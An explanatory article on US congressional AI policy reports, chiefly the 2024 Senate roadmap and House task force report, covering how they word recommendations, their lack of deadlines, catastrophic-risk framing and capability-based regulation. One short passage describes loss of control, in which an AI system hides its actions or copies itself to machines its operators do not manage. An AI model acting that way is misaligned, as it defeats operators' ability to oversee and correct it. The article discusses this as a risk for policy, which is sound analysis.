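# Congressional reports on AI policy and their treatment of catastrophic risk

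## What congressional AI reports are and who writes them

Congressional AI reports are documents in which members of the US Congress, or bodies that work for Congress, describe how artificial intelligence is affecting the country and recommend what to do about it. They have appeared regularly since 2018, when Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary panel of experts. The two best-known reports date from 2024. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (the Senate roadmap) in May, and the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of House members, published its report (the House report) in December. As of December 2026, Congress has several bills before it on the most capable AI models but has passed none.

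Much of the argument over these reports concerns catastrophic risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass death or very large-scale damage. Some of that argument depends on what a report can be expected to do. A roadmap will disappoint readers who expect the force of a draft law or the depth of a research paper.

### The kinds of report

| Document | Who asks for it | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
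| Working group roadmap | A party leader, or a few members acting together | The members of the group and their staff |
| Task force report | The leaders of a chamber | The members whom the leaders appoint, and staff |
| Statutory commission report | Congress, by passing a law | Outside experts, officials and sometimes legislators |
| Committee report on a bill | The standing committee that handled the bill | The committee and its staff |
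| Congressional Research Service report | Members and committees | The service's own analysts |
| Government Accountability Office report | A law, a committee report or a committee's leaders | The office's auditors |

None of these documents is legally binding, so companies, agencies and Congress can ignore all of their recommendations.

A roadmap and a task force report differ mostly in name. Sitting members of Congress sign both, and a leader can set up the group behind either one by announcing it, without passing a law. The group has no statutory budget or end date.

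A statutory commission takes more effort to create because both chambers must pass the law that establishes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 such bodies since 1989. The term has no legal definition, so the report applies five tests: Congress establishes the body, it exists for a limited time, it has an advisory or commemorative role, members of Congress appoint at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. The report also expects a commission to operate independently of Congress, which rules out working groups made up of legislators. A commission can spend more time on a hard subject than legislators can, and bring more expertise to it. Critics respond that commissions cost money, that Congress uses them to avoid difficult decisions, and that decision-makers mostly ignore their recommendations. A policy commission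 has no power to carry out its recommendations itself.

A "committee report" is specifically the written explanation that a standing committee usually sends to the full chamber with a bill it has finished considering. Reports from the Appropriations Committees, which handle spending, come closest to giving orders because they detail how Congress wants agencies to use their money. Saturno and Lynch (2023) explain in *The Appropriations Process* that this text is not legally binding unless Congress incorporates it by reference into the act itself. Agencies tend to follow it anyway.

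Two permanent agencies produce much of the rest. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, works only for Congress and gives policy and legal analysis to members of both parties. Its reports lay out options without recommending one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs and does make recommendations, chiefly to the agencies that run them. GAO (2025) reports that 95% of its work comes from Congress, which sends it about 630 requests and mandates a year. Roughly half are instructions in laws or committee reports, and the defense act for fiscal year 2024 alone contained 95 of them. The other half come from the chair or the senior minority member of a committee. GAO ranks requests from other members last and does not get to them. Legislators may ask GAO any question, but they may not dictate its methods or findings.

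One kind of report can also lead to another. In the Senate roadmap, four senators support a study by the head of GAO to identify federal laws and regulations that affect AI innovation.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a statistical survey from Stanford University, counted AI-related documents from the 116th Congress, which sat from January 2019 to January 2021. Committees and subcommittees commissioned 70 reports on AI, and the Congressional Research Service published 243 that discussed or mentioned it. Together with 173 pieces of legislation, that was more than triple the previous Congress's total. These figures are outdated, since they predate ChatGPT, and they include documents that only touch on AI.

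### From recommendation to law

A recommendation becomes law only if someone turns it into a bill and the bill makes it through the legislative process. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes that process as rarely predictable. In outline, the process has five steps.

1. A member of the House or Senate introduces bill text. Nobody else can. Advice to "consider legislation" on a subject has to become definitions, duties and perhaps penalties, and members usually consult the lawyers in their chamber's Legislative Counsel office to get there.
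2. The bill goes to a committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee with authority over its subject. In the House the Speaker can send different parts of a bill to different committees. In the Senate the whole bill almost always goes to the one committee whose subject predominates. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair decides which ones get attention. To move a bill forward, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on changes, and then approves the result by majority vote.
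3. Both chambers pass the same text. Majority leaders in the House largely control what reaches the floor. In the Senate no simple majority can end debate on most questions, so a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators.
4. The president signs the bill, or vetoes it, within ten days (Sundays do not count). Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, and rarely does.
5. Congress votes the money separately. A law that sets up a program authorizes spending on it but supplies none. Saturno and Lynch note that Congress has no obligation to fund everything it has authorized.

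The senators' largest request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defense, and only appropriations acts could provide that money. They also wanted Congress to create a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers, which would take one bill to authorize the program and another to fund it.

Many bills skip or reorder some of these steps. Congress often uses the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, to pass measures that would struggle on their own. A bill dies if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it, and its supporters have to start again. The Senate roadmap appeared on 15 May 2024, with under eight months of the 118th Congress left. The House report appeared on 17 December 2024, with seventeen days left, so any bill that drew on it would realistically belong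 to the next Congress.

### Why the leaders set up special groups

AI complicates the second step because committees divide government by subject, and AI turns up in nearly every subject. When the roadmap came out, Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, gave a partial list in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*: the Commerce Committee was looking at AI innovation, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs at the federal workforce, Armed Services at the military, and Rules at elections. A bill to test powerful models for dangerous abilities could plausibly belong to several of these committees, and a chair whose committee covers only a small part of the problem has little reason to put it first.

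The senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group said they worked outside the committees partly because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". Schumer added that Congress had almost no experience with AI, whereas it has a long record in health and defense.

Neither the Senate group nor the House task force was a standing committee, so neither could hold a markup or send a bill to the floor. "It's the committees that do the legislating," Schumer told the Senate. The senators therefore gave their conclusions to the same committees whose boundaries had led them to form a separate group, and asked those committees to collaborate closely and agree on shared definitions.

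House leaders instead appointed members of the relevant committees to a task force, which Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced in February 2024. According to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), each leader chose twelve members to represent key committees of jurisdiction. Together the 24 members sat on 20 committees.

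### How the two groups worked

Two Democratic senators, Schumer and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, wrote the Senate roadmap. They began in the summer of 2023 with three briefings for all senators. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* that the briefings were off the record. The last was classified, and was the first such session for the whole Senate on AI alone.

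Nine "AI Insight Forums" followed between September and December 2023. After an opening session, they covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safeguards against AI risks, and national security. More than 150 experts took part, and the senators moderated. The first forum drew most of the press attention because of its guests, who included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates, the president of the AFL-CIO (the largest federation of American unions) and the heads of civil rights groups. Later forums brought together people who seldom agree. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, attended the same innovation forum as Marc Andreessen, an investor who dismisses those risks. By Schumer's count, more than 70 of the 100 senators attended at least one forum.

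The report is 31 pages long, including a list of everyone who attended. The four authors say it covers areas where they found enough agreement to merit bipartisan consideration, and that it is not an exhaustive list of proposals.

Two Californians led the House task force, Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its members consulted more than 100 experts and worked with the committees of jurisdiction as they drafted. Their report is by far the longer of the two, with 15 chapters and 66 key findings. In the release from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, Lieu called the report "only the first step" and said that, because hardware and software were changing so quickly, the members knew there were things they did not know to ask about.

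### What counts as catastrophic risk

"Mass death or damage on a very large scale" is vague, so legislators who want to attach duties to it have had to pick numbers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Fifty casualties is far fewer than a pandemic would cause, and some researchers also use the phrase to include human extinction. People who seem to disagree about catastrophic risk are sometimes talking about harms of different sizes.

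Three forms of catastrophic risk come up repeatedly. The first is AI-assisted weapons, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones. The worry is more that a model will supply missing expertise than that it will invent a new weapon. For example, it could help someone with modest training complete laboratory steps that used to defeat amateurs. Biological weapons get the most attention because a pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released.

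Large cyberattacks are another form of catastrophic risk. A model that can find and exploit software flaws lets a small group attempt what once took a large team of specialists, and the targets might include power grids, hospitals or banks. Both forms involve a person who means harm.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct, for example by hiding what it is doing or copying itself to computers they do not manage. It is the most disputed of the three risks because the threat comes from the system's own behavior and there is no past disaster to study.

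Harms such as bias and fraud differ from catastrophic ones because they are already common and arrive as many separate cases. Fraud costs Americans billions of dollars a year, well over California's threshold in total, but through many individual crimes. A court can compensate someone whom a biased hiring tool rejected, and a regulator can study a thousand such rejections and order the company to fix the tool. Damages are a poor remedy for an event that kills thousands or bankrupts the company responsible. So people who take catastrophic risk seriously tend to want duties that apply before release, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. The evidence for those duties must come largely from tests and forecasts, which skeptics find easier to doubt than a record of injuries.

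The way Congress divides its work also suits one sort of harm better than the other. The Food and Drug Administration is the obvious regulator for a biased diagnostic tool, and congressional committees oversee that agency. No agency or committee is as obviously responsible for a general-purpose model that might help one user with a pathogen and another with an attack on a power grid.

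## How the reports word their recommendations, and why most have no deadline

A recommendation can have six elements that a committee chair may need in order to act on it: a verb that shows how strongly it is meant, an addressee, an action, a deadline, a sum of money and draft legal text. Few recommendations need all six, since a study costs little and advice to an agency may not require a new law. If a recommendation lacks an element it needs, someone in Congress has to supply it, usually through negotiation.

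The ten recommendations below come from the Senate roadmap and the House report. Most concern ordinary subjects such as loans, privacy and research money. Quoted words are the senators' own. The House rows follow the chapter-by-chapter summary in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025).

| Report and subject | Verb | Addressee | Action | Date | Money | Legal text |
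|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate: research spending | "encourages" | Executive branch, Appropriations Committee | Keep assessing how to reach a higher level | "as soon as possible" | At least $32 billion a year | None |
| Senate: computing power and data for researchers | "encourages" | Appropriations and other committees | Authorize and fund a national resource | None | An unstated share of the research money | S. 2714 |
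| Senate: small-business loans | "encourages" | Committees, unnamed | Let a federal loan program cover software and cloud services | None | None | S. 2330 |
| Senate: job statistics | "is encouraged by" | None named | Have the Bureau of Labor Statistics track the effects of automation | None | None | S. 2138 |
| Senate: social scoring | "encourages" | "relevant committees" | Consider a ban | None | None | None |
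| Senate: false election content | "encourages" | AI deployers and content providers | Put "robust protections" in place | Before the "upcoming election" | None | None |
| House: state and federal AI rules | should | Congress | Commission a study of the rules in each sector | None | None | None |
| House: data privacy | should | Congress | Pursue privacy laws that are general and technology-neutral | None | None | None |
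| House: intellectual property | should | Congress | Clarify how existing law applies to AI | None | None | None |
| House: small business | should | Congress | Ease the burden of compliance | None | None | None |

Eight of the ten recommendations have no date. The one on research funding uses the phrase "as soon as possible", and the election deadline applies to companies, not to Congress. Three recommendations cite a bill and one includes its own funding amount, but none has both a date and a bill. The recommendations mostly cover uncontroversial subjects, so the vague wording about extreme risks may partly reflect how both groups wrote about everything.

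### What the authors ask for

The senators' usual verb is "encourage", which they use more than forty times. They use "urge" once, about security clearances for AI specialists, where they ask committees only to "maintain their efforts" at oversight.

The recommendations also differ in how strongly they call for legislation. The senators want committees to "develop legislation" on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but to "consider legislation" on social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behavior. Committees should "consider developing legislation" on public transparency about AI systems, and "consider whether there is a need for legislation" on the unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness. A committee could satisfy that last request by holding one hearing and deciding against a bill.

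The recommendations are often just as vague about who should act. The senators name only the Appropriations Committee and call all the others the "relevant committees". This leaves open which committee is responsible, the same question that had led the senators to form a special group. Any chair can therefore leave a request alone on the assumption that it was meant for a colleague.

The exceptions are the places where the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group pointed to bills that other members could already read. There are six:

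- S. 2714, the CREATE AI Act, would authorize the national pool of computing power and data.
- S. 4178 and S. 4236 contain prize competitions for solving hard technical problems with AI.
- S. 2330 would clarify which software expenses a small-business loan may cover.
- S. 2138 would collect data on jobs lost and created through automation.
- Section 3 of S. 3050 would order a study of gaps in financial regulation.

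When the senators cite a provision, a committee would have definitions and duties to start from, and its members could debate the wording immediately. But the cited provisions all provide for spending, lending or gathering information, and none prohibits companies from doing anything. When the senators discuss limits on companies, such as those on social scoring and high-risk uses of AI, they cite no bill for the committees to work from.

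The House task force used a firmer opening, "Congress should", but often followed it with "study", "support", "monitor" or "explore". It addressed Congress as a whole, an even broader group than "relevant committees". It also made many more recommendations, 89 by its own count and 85 by Kudrin and colleagues' count.

The reports made their most definite recommendations about the government's own use of AI, calling on agencies to disclose information about the data, software and models they use. Such disclosure is easier to recommend because Congress already writes the rules for agencies and no company has to agree. The reports did not propose laws on intellectual property because so many copyright cases were still in court. They found no case at the time for restricting open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run, but left open the possibility of restrictions later.

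Kudrin and colleagues judge that the House report goes beyond the Senate roadmap. That seems right about its coverage and explanations, but it seems to make little progress on dates and draft text. The Senate roadmap uses softer verbs but gives a committee more bills to consider.

### The $32 billion goal

The most specific request in either report is for at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense, but it leaves out the deadline that originally came with that figure. The figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Its 2021 final report, as NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* sets out, called for federal funding for non-defense AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. The yearly doubling also made it possible to check progress before the deadline.

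The four senators kept the sum but dropped the fiscal 2026 deadline. They had a fairly good reason, since that fiscal year would begin on 1 October 2025, less than seventeen months after the roadmap came out. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that the government had spent only about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, of which only $1.8 billion had a core focus on AI. Spending would have had to grow more than tenfold. Congress had also capped its spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the senators asked for emergency appropriations to fill the gap.

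Several reporters restored a date to the proposal. The Hill described it as $32 billion "by 2026", as did KUOW's *Bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to tackle artificial intelligence*. In *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, the headline on the Associated Press story by Jalonick (2024) spread the spending over three years. But Schumer told reporters at a press conference that the money would go out over a period of years, "not all in the first year", according to Washington Technology's *Senate AI roadmap calls for $32 billion for AI programs* (2024).

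Even the size of the request was unclear, so appropriators could not have met it exactly without asking the senators what they meant. The roadmap's written goal is $32 billion a year, but in the Senate, Schumer described "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding", which sounds like a single sum. Spread over three years, that sum would provide a third of the goal each year. Schumer also wanted about the same amount for defense, but the roadmap gives no figure for that, only a promise of funding "commensurate" with national security needs.

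Setting a date would not necessarily have brought the money. NSCAI had set one, and Congress missed it badly. Counting back from 2026, the commission's schedule implied about $4 billion for fiscal 2023, and actual spending that year was behind but not hopelessly so. The target then doubled each year, and spending did not keep up. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with the $16 billion the commission had wanted.

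The date made a shortfall easy to notice. Anyone can check that in fiscal 2025 the government spent about a fifth of what the commission had recommended for that year. A goal of "as soon as possible" doesn't clearly fail in any particular year, so the people who set it never have to explain a miss, and its supporters never have an occasion to demand an explanation.

### The House principles

The House members explained their caution more fully than the senators did. They adopted seven principles. Several are uncontroversial, such as promoting innovation and keeping humans at the center of policy. Three others bear directly on whether Congress needs to pass a law soon.

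Under the novelty principle, legislators should ask whether a problem is new or an old one that now involves AI. A lender that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The members accepted that AI also brings some "truly new" risks, because it can do things that no earlier technology could. They wanted Congress to look harder at whether existing rules cover problems that have appeared only recently.

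Sectoral regulation means that each field's regulator oversees AI in that field. The argument is that a bank regulator already knows banking and can learn enough about AI more easily than a new AI agency could learn about banking, medicine and farming. The members wanted these regulators to use their existing authority and wanted Congress to make sure they have the expertise.

Incremental action means small steps that Congress can revise. In the sentence that got the most attention, the members argued that it is "unreasonable to expect Congress to enact legislation this year" that "could serve as ...". They added that policy would probably have to change along with the technology.

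Some headline writers left out the important second half of that sentence. For example, someone who saw only the Fox News headline, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, would think the task force had told the country not to expect any law soon, though the reporter quoted the sentence correctly further down. Read literally, the sentence rules out very little, because the year had two weeks left and hardly anyone was asking for a final AI law, and the members did not write that a first law should wait.

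Jay Obernolte, the task force's chair, told reporters, "This is not the last word in AI, our report is the beginning," according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. He also said that "something needs to be done" and that the report would matter only if later Congresses carried out some of its advice.

Still, the headlines were partly right. Taken in order, the three principles rule out most reasons for a new law. Existing law covers old problems, a field's regulator can probably handle new problems that fall within that field, and Congress deals with whatever is left, in small steps. People who reason this way will rarely find it natural to set a deadline.

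The filter works less well for a new problem that belongs to no field. An incremental approach could have included dates for such problems, since small steps are easier to schedule than large ones. The members could have asked for a study by summer, a narrow bill by winter and a review two years later, without claiming that their recommendations were final.

Readers disagreed about whether the principles amounted to a plan. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, found the report clear about what to regulate, who should do it and how. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of the industry, saw "few meaningful policy recommendations" in it.

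Part of this is a disagreement about what a recommendation is. Castro considers sending AI problems to existing regulators a decision, and a good one. Brennan wanted new limits on how companies and the government adopt AI, which existing regulators were not going to impose on their own. But even Castro's list of the questions the report answers doesn't include "when".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another supporter of flexible rules, liked the incremental approach but complained that the members had "completely" punted on state AI laws. His objection suggests that people who wanted more regulation were not the only ones who wanted firmer recommendations.

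### The complaint about timelines

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for laws against catastrophic AI risks, bluntly criticized the Senate roadmap within a day of its release. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the roadmap "has no destination" and complained that a year of listening sessions had produced no draft legislation.

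In support, Green-Lowe quoted Schumer, who had argued a year earlier that Congress's approach to AI "must be fast-moving". He also pointed out that his own organization, a small nonprofit, had already published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced AI Act, so the Senate's leaders could presumably draft one in that time too. The model bill would create an office with authority to collect information about dangerous AI capabilities and prepare to intervene.

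Green-Lowe's complaint is a little unfair. He accused the senators of urging Congress merely to "analyze" risks without backing concrete legislation, but they had pointed to six bills. Drafting a bill is also much easier when nobody from the other party has to sign it. His criticism was more accurate on AI safety, his own subject, because none of the provisions the senators cited would place a safety duty on the developers of powerful models.

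*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) makes a milder version of the same point. Kevin Frazier, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, set out to summarize the roadmap neutrally and called it a crucial step. He also reported a widespread feeling that it was "woefully light on details", which surprised him given how long the senators had worked on it. Some of his examples concern missing definitions and methods rather than dates. The senators devoted a chapter to "high impact uses" of AI without clearly defining them, and they wanted workers and the public to have a voice in AI development without specifying how.

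The Center for AI Policy was warmer about the House report, which appeared seven months later. It praised the members for taking risk seriously and for supporting research, standards and evaluations. It also repeated its complaint, more precisely this time. It said the members had conceded in their introduction that some AI threats may need new regulatory frameworks, but the chapters that followed did not explain "how or when these frameworks will be created".

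That criticism is better than the one about the missing destination, because it uses the members' own reasoning. Legislators who accept that a new framework may be necessary can reasonably be expected to say what evidence would settle the question and when they intend to look at it. By January the tone was harsher again, and Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025) called for "decisive action" after two years of deliberation.

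Groups concerned with quite different harms also wanted Congress to act quickly. In the responses that Iyer and Hendrix gathered, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued that both chambers had now analyzed the issue and that there was "not a moment to lose" in passing civil rights legislation on AI. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, compared AI to social media, where Congress had waited for two decades while the harms accumulated. She named a year, 2025, but most of the critics who wanted a timeline asked only for immediate action.

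### Could the authors have set target dates?

Schumer answered his critics by saying the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, which do the legislating. Ambrose quotes him describing the group's work as a "supplement" to theirs, with the specifics left to them. This accurately describes who holds power in Congress and explains why the senators could not order a vote by September.

The senators behind the roadmap had no power over committees, but they could still have suggested a deadline, since nothing in the roadmap is binding. NSCAI had no power over committees either, and it set a target of fiscal 2026. In his speech on the day of the roadmap's release, Schumer spoke of "the hope of passing legislation by the end of the year" and pointed out that the Rules Committee was working on three election bills that same day.

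Schumer gave a target in his speech, but it was missing from the document that committees were supposed to use. As majority leader, he largely decided what the Senate took up, so he could also have offered floor time in the autumn for any AI bill that a committee had finished by then. He could not have guaranteed the votes, but a chair with a crowded agenda might have put AI higher on it.

Another defense is that an early law, written around one generation of AI systems, could fail to cover the dangers of the next or forbid things that turn out to be harmless. This reasoning underlies the House's incremental principle and has considerable merit. On copyright, for example, a statute could conflict with a court decision a few months later. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty objected, in the responses collected by Iyer and Hendrix, that courts could take years, and that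 by then a whole industry would have grown up on unlicensed work.

Both of them could be right, and a date might still help. The worry about bad fit is about fixing a rule's content too early, which is no reason to leave the study of state and federal AI rules without a due date, since a study commits Congress to nothing. Where the timing depends on the courts, a committee could promise a hearing within some number of months after a major ruling. A law can also have an expiry date, so that Congress has to review it. Deadlines do have drawbacks, since the rush may lead an agency to submit a thin study or legislators to pass whatever text is ready. These are reasons to choose dates carefully, and they apply much more to laws than to studies.

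The strongest defense of leaving out details such as deadlines is that the two parties have to give them up to reach agreement. Schumer told the Senate that bipartisanship "means compromise by Democrats and Republicans", and he thought getting nothing done would be worse. The House task force was evenly split between the parties, and according to NOTUS its members adopted their report unanimously. A member who opposes a new law can sign a request to consider one, but can't easily sign a request to pass one by June.

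Later events support this. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a comprehensive AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes 269 pages with audits every six months, daily penalties and an automatic expiry after three years, so the draft has nearly everything that the 2024 recommendations lack. But Ted Lieu, who had led the House task force with Obernolte and agreed with him on its 89 recommendations, did not support the draft. Hendrix recounts in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic group on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

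This defense mostly rules out even target dates for contested laws. On some subjects, leaving out the date was probably the compromise, because legislators who like the current rules benefit from delay. State AI laws are a likely example, since members who wanted to keep them and members who wanted to override them could both accept a study with no deadline. It is harder to see how a date would have threatened consensus on the small-business loan bill or the collection of job statistics, because the senators already agreed on those and the text existed.

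Deadlines also faced a practical obstacle that had little to do with either party's views, since someone has to remain in place to follow up on them. The House task force's work ended when it delivered its report, and the new Congress that began in January 2025 had its own priorities, as did the incoming Trump administration. NOTUS reported that Ami Bera, a Democratic member, hoped the task force would continue or become a formal subcommittee. Obernolte did not yet know what would happen to it. The members could have recommended a successor to report on progress each year, which might have done more than deadlines alone.

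### AI progress while Congress deliberated

How much a missing deadline matters depends on how fast AI is changing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has developed one way to measure this. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model has a "time horizon" of one hour if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

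The figures below for named models come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The November 2026 figure comes from METR's report of that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

| Date | In Congress | Time horizon of leading models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| May 2024 | Senate roadmap | |
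| December 2024 | House report | 40 minutes (o1) |
| March 2025 | | About an hour |
| August 2025 | | 3 hours (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | First comprehensive House draft | |
| November 2026 | | Up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks |

Nearly eighteen months passed between the House report and the June 2026 draft. In the first fourteen months, the time horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 18. METR estimated in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold over a two-year Congress.

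These numbers are much less exact than they look. Lee notes that METR's plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limits. The November 2026 figure comes from a new set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier figures. The tasks are also largely software work with answers a computer can check.

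In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data about OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that real work is messier, and that models handle much shorter stretches of it than the benchmark suggests. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast what AI will do in offices. It weakens the comparison with Congress less, because that comparison only requires the models of 2026 to be far more capable than those of 2024. Naam also describes AI capabilities as impressive and growing, though more slowly than forecast.

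The comparison shows how quickly a request to "explore" a subject can go out of date. When the senators wrote their roadmap, AI systems could do only a few minutes of work on a software project. A committee that took up the Senate roadmap's advice on testing two years later would have been dealing with systems that could work through a long project. A longer time horizon doesn't measure danger, though. A model that can do a day's programming may or may not help anyone build a weapon, and finding out takes different tests.

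This speed supports both sides of the argument about deadlines. The House members feared that early rules would fit badly, and a law built closely around the models of December 2024 would have needed revision well before 2026. Their critics feared delay, and with each month that passed, the first federal rules would apply to more capable systems, with less time to learn from mistakes. Congress can give a law an expiry date in case it fits badly, and set a target date for passing it to limit delay. Obernolte and Trahan put a three-year expiry into their draft but, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, gave no timeline for formally introducing it.

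## What the Senate roadmap says about extreme risks

The roadmap from the Senate AI Working Group's four senators mentions "potential doomsday scenarios" in its second sentence, at the end of a list of AI's possible dangers. The phrase doesn't appear again until the appendix, which is also the only place the words "catastrophic" and "existential" appear. The recommendations refer instead to "long-term risks" and "powerful AI systems", so readers have to work out which ones would matter if a model could help someone kill thousands of people. Most of these are in the chapters on safeguards and national security.

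### The safeguards chapter

The chapter "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" is about a page long. It opens by asking companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". This voluntary request is the closest the senators come to a rule against releasing a dangerous model. Some of the standards didn't exist yet, since the senators go on to ask committees to support the development of standard tests.

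The chapter has seven requests for the committees:

- Consider a set of rules based on what AI systems can do. The rules should cover short-, medium- and long-term risks, protect trade secrets, leave room for innovation and change as research advances.
- Support better testing, including red-teaming (in which experts try to make a model misbehave), commercial audits and rewards for people who report flaws.
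- Develop an "analytical framework" that specifies when the law should require an evaluation before release.
- Explore proxy metrics, which are indirect measures to use while tests cannot measure a capability directly.
- Investigate how the risks differ between closed models and models that anyone can download.
- Explore whether AI needs an information sharing and analysis center, through which companies and the government could monitor risks together.
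- Develop legislation to advance research on the risks that particular capabilities pose.

Only the request about research is explicitly for legislation. The request about evaluation before release is probably the most important for catastrophic risk, but it would not itself require anyone to test. A committee would first have to write criteria for when testing should be compulsory, and Congress would then have to pass a law applying them.

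### Choosing which models to regulate

According to the senators, forum participants proposed several ways to decide which AI systems need rules. Some wanted to use technical specifications, such as the computing power used to train a model or its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). Others wanted to classify systems by use, so that a model that screens job applicants would face stricter rules than one that recommends films. The senators favored a capability-based regime, where a developer's duties depend on what the model can do.

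They didn't describe how it would work. In practice it would need roughly these steps:

1. A regulator lists the dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen.
2. Scientists design a test for each capability and decide what result is too dangerous.
3. The developer, or an outside tester, runs the tests before release.
4. The results determine the duties. A developer might have to add safeguards, sell only to vetted customers or keep the model off the market.
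5. The regulator revises the list and the tests as knowledge improves.

Suppose a company trains a model with 120 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this model takes 6 × 120 billion × 28 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The company sells it as a customer service assistant, but in tests it can also guide people with no laboratory training through the steps of making a dangerous virus.

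| Basis of the rule | What the regulator checks | Outcome for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Exempt, at a fifth of the threshold |
| Parameters, with a threshold of 100 billion | 120 billion | Covered, with the same duties as a harmless model of that size |
| Type of use | Customer service | Ordinary consumer rules, with nothing about viruses |
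| Capability | Useful help with a virus | Covered, and the company must deal with that danger before release |

A lower computing threshold would cover this model, but also many harmless ones. If a hospital bought the model, the use-based rule would apply different requirements to it, even though the model would be the same. The medical rules would probably not address the virus either.

The capability rule works best here, but only because someone ran the right test. Such a test needs specialists and time, and a reassuring result may just mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Nobody can test every model this thoroughly, so a regulator needs a quick, simple way to decide which ones to test.

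Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) calls training compute the best objective predictor so far of a model's capabilities before it is tested. The institute also warns that a single threshold would miss dangerous models as training became more efficient, and that companies would try to stay just under it. A sensible regime would probably use training compute to select models for testing, then use the test results to decide which duties apply. The Senate roadmap allows that combination but doesn't propose it.

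The Senate roadmap also keeps use-based rules for other purposes. Its chapter on high-impact uses suggests case-by-case requirements, "if necessary", for high-risk applications. The Future of Life Institute accepts this approach for specialized systems, such as a model that only evaluates loans, but thinks it fails for general-purpose models, which have no obvious regulator.

### The national security chapter

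The senators' most direct request about future AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They acknowledge "significant" uncertainty about AGI and say that experts do not agree on a definition. They therefore ask committees to define AGI with expert help, describe how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and develop a policy framework based on that analysis.

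The order of these steps is a problem, because policy that has to wait for an agreed definition and a forecast may be delayed for a long time. The Future of Life Institute considers a definition worthwhile but says it should not be a precondition for regulation, since risk rises gradually with capability and some dangers come well before AGI. That seems right, because a regulator can find out whether a model helps people make a virus without deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

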